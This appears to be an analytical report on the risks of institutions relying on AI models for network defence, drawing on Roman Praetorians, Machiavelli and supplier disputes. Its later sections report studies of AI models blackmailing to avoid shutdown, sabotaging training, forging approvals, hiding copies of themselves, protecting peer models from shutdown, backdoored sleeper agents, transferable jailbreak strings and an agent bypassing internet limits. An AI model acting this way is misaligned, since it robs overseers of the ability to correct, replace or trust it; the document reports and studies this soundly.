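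Some results are more encouraging. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to build, defend and test software, cites an experiment in which the average number of failures fell from about 387 to 131 when three AI-written versions of a program voted on each result. An institution may also be able to choose models that differ more than most. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared 38 models on ten groups of tests, using a measure of how differently they seem to produce their answers. Pairs that differed more on this measure failed together less often, and the models' abilities did not explain the difference.

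Human programmers make the same mistakes as one another too. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of one program. In a million tests, two or more versions failed together over a thousand times, far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

None of these experiments measured how often two current models miss the same break-in. They give good reason to reject the 0.25% in the example, but they don't establish that 3.1% is right. An institution could measure the correlation for its own models by running them on the same staged attacks.

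### What the models have in common

Companies train their models on much of the same public text and code. If most published examples of some task contain the same security mistake, models from several companies will learn it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* reports that nine models from various companies made broadly the same coding errors. Developers also use similar training methods and measure their progress with the same tests, so they find and fix much the same weaknesses and leave others unfixed.

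Developers have trained many models on the output of other models, a process called distillation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released several small models made by training versions of Qwen and Llama on the output of its R1 model. The same month, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on output from OpenAI's models. If that is true, a customer that kept a DeepSeek model in case GPT had a hidden fault would have had less protection than two independent models would give.

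Distillation can also help attackers. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues searched for strings of text that would make Vicuna, an open-weight model, answer harmful requests, and then tried them on models they could not inspect. The strings worked on GPT-3.5 in nearly 90% of cases and on GPT-4 in about half, but on Claude 2 in only 2%. Zou and colleagues suggested that the GPT models may have been more vulnerable because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT conversations.

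The models in that experiment are long out of date, but an attacker can still use the method. The formula for two models assumes that attackers don't tailor their attacks to the models in use. An attacker who can practise on copies of both will keep trying until he finds an attack that both miss. Claude 2's resistance is a reason to use models with different origins, though this doesn't guarantee protection.

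An institution can itself create a fault that all its models share. If it gives them the same list of trusted addresses, and an attacker's address is on the list, they may all let the attacker in.

The models also depend on shared equipment. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, kept many people from reaching either ChatGPT or Claude for several hours. The cause was an oversized file used by a security tool that detects automated visitors. Large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft each host models from several suppliers, so a customer that gets all its models through one of them could lose access to them all in a single outage.

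Chips are a slower risk. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips that AI companies use, whether Nvidia, Google or Amazon designed them. If its factories stopped, models already in use would keep running, but every supplier would have trouble adding capacity or training the next version.

### Comparing the remedies

A supplier may stop providing its model, or all the available models may have the same fault. Most remedies deal only with the supplier.

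| Remedy | If one supplier withdraws | If all models share a fault | Who has tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable prompts and data | Shortens the gap | No help | Tursio and Verint, when they had to change models |
| Accredited standby | Nearly closes the gap | Little help | The Pentagon, in part |
| Switching drills | Show whether the standby works | No help | Netflix, for cloud failures |
| Open-weight model on the institution's own computers | Keeps working, but becomes outdated | Little help | Verint adopted an open-weight model |
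| Human fallback | Gives slower and weaker protection | Some protection, if staff stay in practice | Ukraine's power companies, in 2015 |

The cheapest first step is to make prompts and data portable. An institution can keep its logs and test questions and write down what each prompt is supposed to achieve. These records also help with ordinary upgrades, so the money isn't wasted if the supplier never causes trouble.

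A standby model takes more work to maintain because each new version needs approval, but an institution can save work by preparing it only for essential tasks. If only five of an agency's 40 workflows protect the network, and each workflow takes three staff-weeks to convert, preparing those five would take 15 staff-weeks, compared with 120 for all 40.

A standby that has been approved and prepared may still fail in an emergency. Netflix, which runs its video service on Amazon's cloud, practised for outages by moving all its traffic out of one of Amazon's regions. When part of Amazon's cloud failed in September 2015, Netflix moved its traffic elsewhere with only a brief disruption, and it credited these drills. Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to plan and test how they would leave important technology suppliers.

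A drill with AI models would be harder in one respect than Netflix's, because Netflix moved its traffic to computers running the same software, while a different AI model may behave differently. An institution could send one day's alerts to the standby each month and compare the results. It would probably find format errors and hung commands, which are easy to fix in advance but disruptive during an attack. Its analysts would also learn how the standby behaves. They should keep the usual model running alongside it, at least at first, so that a bad drill doesn't leave the network exposed.

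An institution that runs an open-weight model on its own computers is protected from more kinds of withdrawal than one that keeps a second supplier's model on standby. Neither a cloud outage nor a government order to the supplier will stop the model. The Pentagon had much the same protection with its own copies of Claude. But an open-weight model gradually becomes outdated, and the computers it needs may sit idle most of the time.

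None of these remedies helps much if every available model misses the same kind of attack. In that case, an institution needs protection that doesn't rely on a model's judgement. Dividing networks and patching software promptly still limit what an intruder can do, and trained staff can look for intruders themselves. Their skills fade without practice, so looking for intruders has to be part of their normal work.

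Human analysts will also miss whatever a model misses if they investigate only the alerts it ranks highest. They could check a random sample of the events it labeled harmless, but real attacks are so rare that they would seldom find one. If a network records a million events a day and the models overlook three that are part of attacks, analysts who check 1,000 random events a day would find one about once a year.

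Staged attacks are a much better test. The institution hires testers to break into its network without telling the analysts when, then compares what the testers did with what the models and analysts detected. The European rules require the most important financial firms to do this at least every three years. That is probably not often enough, since AI models change every few months. The testers should also devise their own methods, because testers who plan an attack with a model may overlook the same things as the models defending the network.

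## Who gains power when an AI system becomes indispensable?

The Praetorians could auction the empire because they knew that nobody else near Rome could protect an emperor. Whoever controls an institution's AI could apply similar pressure if the institution has no tested backup and no staff trained to take over. They would have to know that the institution needs the AI, want something from the institution, and be able to stop or weaken the protection.

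A supplier meets all these conditions. It knows its customers, wants them to pay and follow its terms, and controls either access to the model or the next version of it. An integrator has similar control over the software around the model. A government can give orders to suppliers in its territory. In June 2026, for example, United States export controls led Anthropic to switch off two models. It is much less clear whether a model could exploit its own position, because it would need aims of its own and some way to act on them.

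### An army strong enough to overthrow its ruler

A force strong enough to protect a government is usually strong enough to overthrow it, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. Outside enemies force a ruler to strengthen his army, which seems to give him more reason to fear it, but *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) argued that a general who seizes power also takes over the ruler's enemies. After Mali's soldiers overthrew their president in March 2012, for example, the country still had to deal with the Tuareg rebellion in the north.

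A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect. A general's coup would have a 60% chance of success, and a failed coup is worth nothing to him. Ruling is worth 100 to him and loyal service is worth 40, but he gets either value only if he survives the enemy.

| Enemy | Chance of surviving it | Value of a coup | Value of loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.9 either way | 0.6 × 0.9 × 100 = 54 | 0.9 × 40 = 36 |
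| Strong | 0.3 after a coup, 0.7 if loyal | 0.6 × 0.3 × 100 = 18 | 0.7 × 40 = 28 |

The general rebels when the enemy is weak and stays loyal when it is strong.

The example assumes that a coup damages the army's ability to fight, but McMahon and Slantchev's own model doesn't need to. In their model, the general has the same chance, s, of beating the enemy whether he rules or serves, but attempting a coup reduces his payoff by a fixed amount. If that amount is 10, a coup is worth 60s − 10 and loyalty is worth 40s, so he stays loyal whenever s is 0.5 or less. A strong enemy makes the throne less valuable to the general, because he would probably soon lose it, while the reduction for attempting a coup stays the same.

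In this model, a ruler who knows the enemy's strength never suffers a coup. He can pick a general from a group that does well under his rule, and if that isn't enough, he can give the general fewer troops, though the army may then lose to the enemy. Coups happen when the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does. A ruler who wrongly fears a strong enemy provides a large army, and the general, who knows the enemy is weak, turns the army on him.

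McMahon and Slantchev point to two studies in which coups were less likely when a country was at war or in a crisis. They acknowledge that these studies give other explanations for the pattern, such as that soldiers at the front have fewer chances to plot. Mali doesn't fit the theory well. Its soldiers staged a coup in the middle of a serious war, and within two weeks the rebels they had been fighting held the main towns of the north. The coup was as damaging as the model implies, but this didn't deter the plotters. The Praetorians also sold the empire even though generals on the frontiers had armies that could march on Rome, and one of those armies did so and dismissed them. The model assumes that only the ruler can misjudge a threat, but guards can too.

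The point about information applies well to AI, because customers learn how dangerous attackers have become partly from the companies that sell the defences. Outsiders couldn't check most of the flaws that Anthropic counted in Project Glasswing. A supplier can benefit from this without lying, since it has little reason to correct a customer who overestimates the threat. That customer may then give an AI system far more access than the job requires.

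### Guards who stand aside

A general can also betray a ruler by refusing to fight. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, argued that this is the main reason dictators fear competent armies, since such armies often survive a change of regime intact. In February 2011, Egypt's army refused to fire on crowds demanding President Hosni Mubarak's resignation, and its generals governed the country after he fell.

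Suppose the general facing the strong enemy could stand aside, with a 0.9 chance that the victors would keep him in a post worth 35. Standing aside is then worth 31.5, more than the 28 he gets from loyalty. If the victors would shoot him instead, standing aside is worth nothing, so he fights. Paine concludes that a competent army stays loyal only against radical movements that threaten everyone at the top of the regime.

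In both theories a guard is loyal because the enemy threatens him as well as the ruler. An AI supplier mostly doesn't share its customer's danger. If attackers break into a hospital, the hospital may have to turn patients away for weeks, while the company whose model was guarding it loses at most a customer. The example can represent this by setting the guard's own chance of survival to 1 in every case. A coup is then worth 60 and loyalty 40, however strong the enemy is. A supplier's equivalent of a coup is milder, such as a higher price or a new condition. Stronger attackers therefore make the customer need the supplier more, without giving the supplier much more reason to treat the customer well.

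Some suppliers share part of the danger. An American company would suffer if the United States lost a major war, and foreign spies have good reason to attack AI companies directly to steal their models. But a hospital or a foreign ministry can't assume that a serious attack on it would also harm its supplier.

A model can outlast the people in charge of it even more easily than Egypt's army outlasted its ruler. An intruder who takes over a network and obtains the right passwords may be able to use the institution's own AI for his own purposes. This requires no disloyalty from the system, because it follows instructions from whoever controls the account.

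### Hired captains

Niccolò Machiavelli, who had served Florence as a diplomat and organised its militia, warned against hired soldiers in the twelfth chapter of *The Prince*, written around 1513. He thought they stayed in the field only for a little pay, which was not enough to make them die for their employer. He expected a bad captain to lose the war and a good one to pursue his own greatness at his employer's expense.

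One of Machiavelli's examples closely resembles the problem of the irreplaceable guard. Venice hired the captain Carmagnola to fight Milan, and he won much territory before his efforts slackened. In Machiavelli's account, the Venetians decided that they could no longer win with him because he no longer wanted to, but that dismissing him would lose them what he had conquered, so they executed him in 1432.

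Like these captains, AI suppliers work for pay and serve several employers. They have no army to use against a customer, but they can refuse a request or withdraw, alter, or stop developing their product.

A supplier can refuse requests from an institution that has no good substitute for its product. In 2022 Ukraine's forces relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Musk refused an emergency request to extend coverage to Sevastopol, in Crimea, for an attack on the Russian fleet. He later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Ukraine kept using Starlink because it had nothing comparable for its troops at the front. Starlink is not an AI system, but an AI supplier can refuse in the same way, or train its model to decline.

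On 28 August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a programming tool that lets users choose among models from several companies. SpaceX had just completed its purchase of the company behind Cursor, a deal that Shah and Kalia reported was worth $60 billion. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI proposed to cut off access on 12 November, the longest notice the contract allowed, and would not give Cursor any future models in the meantime.

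OpenAI's stated reason was that it could not trust SpaceX to keep to its terms. It said Musk had admitted under oath that another of his companies, xAI, had broken them. But OpenAI also sells a rival programming tool, Codex, and had been fighting Musk in court. The consultancy IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision turned access to models into a competitive weapon. A customer in Cursor's position can't easily tell whether its supplier is enforcing a contract or hurting a competitor, and would lose the models in either case.

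The threat had little force because Cursor had alternatives. Business Today's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* quotes Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, who said OpenAI's models handled about 5% of Cursor users' traffic. Within hours, Anthropic said it would provide more computing capacity for Claude on Cursor. Musk wrote that he "couldn't care less". Cursor was still in talks with OpenAI to settle the dispute, which suggests that even 5% mattered somewhat. Cursor also became more dependent on Anthropic, which sells a rival programming tool.

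**Alteration.** In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in response to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation. Users noticed quickly because the change was so crude, but a supplier or a disloyal employee could make a subtler one. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write sound code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and to plant flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. The D.C. Circuit worried about the same kind of influence through Anthropic's updates, although Hubinger's experiment did not test whether any supplier would do such a thing.

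A supplier may stop work for reasons unrelated to the customer. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training got around limits on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI said it would pause training, evaluation and most tool use for its most capable models. The press treated this mainly as a halt to training, which would leave customers with the models they already had. A short pause does defenders little harm, but a long one could let attackers catch up, since the developers of open-weight models might not pause. Customers who depend on regular improvements therefore have a reason to oppose a pause even when it would make the models safer.

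### What restrains a supplier

The need for revenue restrains suppliers, but it protects customers as a group better than it protects any one of them. Anthropic was willing to lose its agreement with the Pentagon rather than drop its two limits on the use of Claude, but losing every federal agency and defence contractor would have cost it far more. A small customer has almost no such influence unless it can persuade others to complain with it.

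A contract can require notice, the return of data and continued service during a transition. But Cursor's contract also gave OpenAI the right to leave. A customer can sue over a breach, but damages paid two years later don't protect its network in the meantime.

A company that cuts off a customer without a good reason damages its reputation and gives its other customers a reason to keep a second supplier ready. OpenAI reduced this risk by specifically blaming the conduct of Musk's companies in its notice, so that other customers could conclude that they were safe. However, if the leading suppliers all set similar conditions, customers who dislike those conditions have no better alternative, and none of the suppliers loses much business.

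### Integrators and governments

Cursor is an integrator, and its dispute with OpenAI shows how an integrator can gain power when several models do similar work. It can send users to another supplier's model without making them learn a new tool, which weakens every supplier it deals with. Its users gain some protection from suppliers but depend more on Cursor. IDC noted that developers could still connect their own OpenAI accounts to the tool, so they kept some access to OpenAI's models even after OpenAI withdrew. A customer of a closed military system may be unable to bypass its integrator in this way.

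Governments have power that neither suppliers nor integrators can bargain away, because a country's law may force a supplier to drop a foreign customer it wants to keep. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court. The court nevertheless decided later that year to replace Microsoft's office software with an open-source German product.

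Machiavelli thought auxiliaries, troops borrowed from another ruler, were more dangerous than mercenaries because they arrive united and already obey someone else. A European ministry that uses an American model is in much the same position, since even a reliable supplier may have to follow orders from Washington. The American government is better placed because it can give the supplier orders. But it still had trouble getting its way with Anthropic, and its threat to compel the company under the Defense Production Act was never tested.

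### Models that expect to be replaced

Experiments on whether a model would resist replacement began to draw wide attention in 2025, when Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*. In the best-known test, a model managing a fictional company's email learned that an employee planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Models from several companies threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the employee up to 96% of the time, and that no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards has done so in this test.

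*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the same research, traces the blackmail to a gap in training. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of conversations, with no examples of an AI using tools to do a job. The model seemed to treat the test as the opening of a dramatic story and to behave as the AI in such a story would. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

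The remedies they tried make the perfect scores harder to interpret. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples of an AI behaving well in very similar tests cut its average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also gave good reasons for behaving well cut it to about 3%. But training on copies of a test can improve the score without improving the model much elsewhere, and Kutasov and colleagues call this risky because it hides the problem. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such copies. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers suppressed the internal activity by which that model recognises a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. Some of its good behaviour therefore probably depended on recognising the test.

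Lynch and colleagues also built new simulated workplaces, in which an AI auditor played the human colleagues. In one, a research agent objected to training that would remove a model's ability to say it withdrew its consent. They ran the scenario 20 times with each of twelve models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once, and the other ten models never did, though all of them sometimes interfered openly.

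In two further simulations, Gemini acted more like a guard who fears dismissal. In the first, it was working as a cybersecurity agent and read messages about a review that might restrict its freedom to act. A manager then gave it loose instructions to strengthen the defences and boarded a flight. Gemini installed security procedures without permission, forged her name as the approver and deleted files after learning that it might lose its access. In the second, Gemini copied its memory files to a public website when its operator began to shut it down. When told to remove them, it made a secret copy, although its original instructions were to accept a shutdown gracefully. Lynch and colleagues offer these as examples and do not estimate how often such behaviour would happen.

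Models may also protect one another. A team led by Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song tested eight models for *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. In some tests, a model had to grade another AI system after reading documents showing that the two had worked together before. All eight models sometimes protected the other system, for example by introducing errors or disabling a shutdown process. They did so at rates of up to 99% when the other system had been cooperative. They also protected themselves more when another model was present. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) adds that some models changed the scores only when they thought nobody was watching.

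The researchers suggested to Fortune (2026) that the models might be copying human loyalty or might dislike harming anyone. A follow-up, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, supports the second explanation. It replaced the other AI with a human employee who would lose his job after a low score. Across four models, the protection was no stronger for an AI than for the human. The rate of protection also changed with the software and with how long a model reasoned. These results make it less likely that the models are conspiring, but an institution that asks one model whether to retire another would still get a biased answer.

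Lynch and colleagues found a similar bias in models that check other models' work. They gave Claude models 18 transcripts in which an AI had refused an instruction, and asked whether the AI had complied. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly answered "compliant" 74.4% of the time when told that answering "non-compliant" would help train such refusals away. When they reversed the consequence, it was wrong only 3.3% of the time. A stricter definition of compliance reduced the first figure to about 7%. The refusals concerned surveillance and the distress of AI systems, which Claude models tend to treat as moral questions. Models from other companies made far fewer of these errors.

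All these scenarios are artificial. Lynch and colleagues searched for situations that would produce bad behaviour, often adjusting the details for a particular model, and they warn against using the rates to rank models. In 12 of its 20 sabotage runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. Suspicion of a test does not obviously explain what it did, but the runs are too few to be sure.

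Simpler tests give mixed results. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which models answering a series of questions learned that asking for the next one would run a script to switch them off. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. Some models resisted, but the paper treats most of the results for twelve others as evidence against widespread resistance. It also distinguishes the claim that some systems resist in some situations from the much stronger claim that future systems would resist even if this caused a catastrophe.

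In these tests, the models gained leverage from a secret, access to files or control of a grade. None threatened to stop protecting an institution that depended on them. The experiments suggest that some models will sometimes act to avoid replacement, at least in simulations, but they provide little evidence that a model would use its indispensability to bargain, as the Praetorians did. Suppliers, however, have already imposed conditions on customers who could not easily leave.

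### How an AI guard differs from a human one

Dismissed guards may join the enemy, as Vitellius's former Praetorians did. A model can't do this after an institution switches it off, although the institution's enemies may be able to buy the same model. If the institution holds its own copy, it can also restore the old model within hours if the replacement fails. Galba could not have recalled his German bodyguards so quickly, and they might have refused to come. The ability to restore the old model makes a mistaken dismissal much less harmful, so the institution can try a replacement sooner.

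The copy also keeps working without the supplier's consent. A customer that reaches the model over the internet gets neither advantage.

People can examine a model far more closely than they can examine a soldier. They can read everything it wrote, put it through the same situation a thousand times with small changes, and alter the activity inside it, as the researchers did with Sonnet 4.5. Pertinax had no similar way to test Laetus. But Hubinger's models behaved well until a particular date appeared in the prompt, so a tester who did not try that date would have missed the flaw.

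A serious drawback of copying is that thousands of copies of one model may share a flaw, so an attacker who finds a message that works on one can send it to the rest. Human guards differ, as they did when Pertinax won over nearly all of the guards who attacked him, and plotters have to recruit them one at a time, in secret, and risk being reported. Copies won't always act alike, since Gemini hid its sabotage in only about half of its runs of the same scenario, but an attacker who can try thousands of them doesn't need every attempt to work.

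Replacing human guards with AI could also give the ruler more power. Hume thought that even a despot had to lead his guards by their opinion, because they could refuse to obey him. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this limit. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with systems loyal only to him, or the head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that a government later buys. This would require AI much more capable than any available when the report came out, and armies would have to put it in charge of weapons or other essential work.

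Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. An institution worried about depending on one supplier would also want several, but it might put all their systems under one commander. That would not address Forethought's main worry, which is that one person could use them to seize power. Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes, and a leader who wanted guards with no opinions of their own would have good reason to remove them.
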